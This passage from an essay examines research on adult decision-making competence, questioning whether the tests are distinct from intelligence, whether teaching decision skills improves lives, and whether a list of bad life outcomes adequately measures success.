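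Intelligence could also explain some of the link between decision skill and better outcomes. The same researchers' first study of these participants, in 2007, controlled for cognitive ability as well and still found a link. *Robustness of Adult Decision-Making Competence* followed people from age 19 to 30 and found that their decision skills at the two ages were correlated even after controlling for cognitive ability. *Decision-making competence*, a review of this research, suggests that the tests also measure motivation, experience and the ability to manage emotions. So decision skill seems to be a fairly stable trait that is partly distinct from intelligence.

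This doesn't show that teaching people to decide better would improve their lives. Parker and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Jacobson and others in which high-school students became better at decision tasks after lessons in decision making. That is encouraging, but it is only evidence of better test performance. To find out whether such lessons prevent bankruptcies, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to take them and then track everyone for years. Until then, something else, such as patience or a stable home, may explain why people who do well on the tasks also stay out of trouble.

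### What the list of bad outcomes leaves out

Parker and colleagues admit that some outcomes on their list may be the best available in a bad situation. Divorce can be a good way to end a miserable marriage, or it may be the other spouse's decision. A woman who spends a night in jail for joining a peaceful protest gets the same mark as a man arrested for a bar fight. The list also includes lending someone more than $50 and never getting it back, but a generous person might lend money to a desperate friend without much hope of repayment and never regret it.

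The list includes only bad outcomes, so it doesn't measure what people missed. Someone who never changes jobs, falls in love or lends money to a friend could score very well on it, though they might be doing very poorly on the broad reading of success.

*Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* (2015) argues that nobody can define decision-making skill without saying what counts as a good outcome. It distinguishes outcomes that an outsider can check, such as a bankruptcy, from a person's own view of how things turned out, and describes the choice of criteria as unsettled. The narrow reading of success favours the first kind because it is easier to check. The broad reading requires the second kind too, but people can misjudge their own lives. The academic who measured her career by citations, for example, might have said it was going very well.

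Both kinds of measure can also miss what happens to other people. Parker and colleagues asked whether participants had been charged with drunk driving, but not whether they had frightened somebody by driving drunk. To find out how well Ruth has done by her own values, a researcher would have to ask her what they are and then talk to Daniel. If she also values dealing honestly with her firm, the researcher would need to know what she told her manager about the weeknights, even if it didn't affect the outcome.
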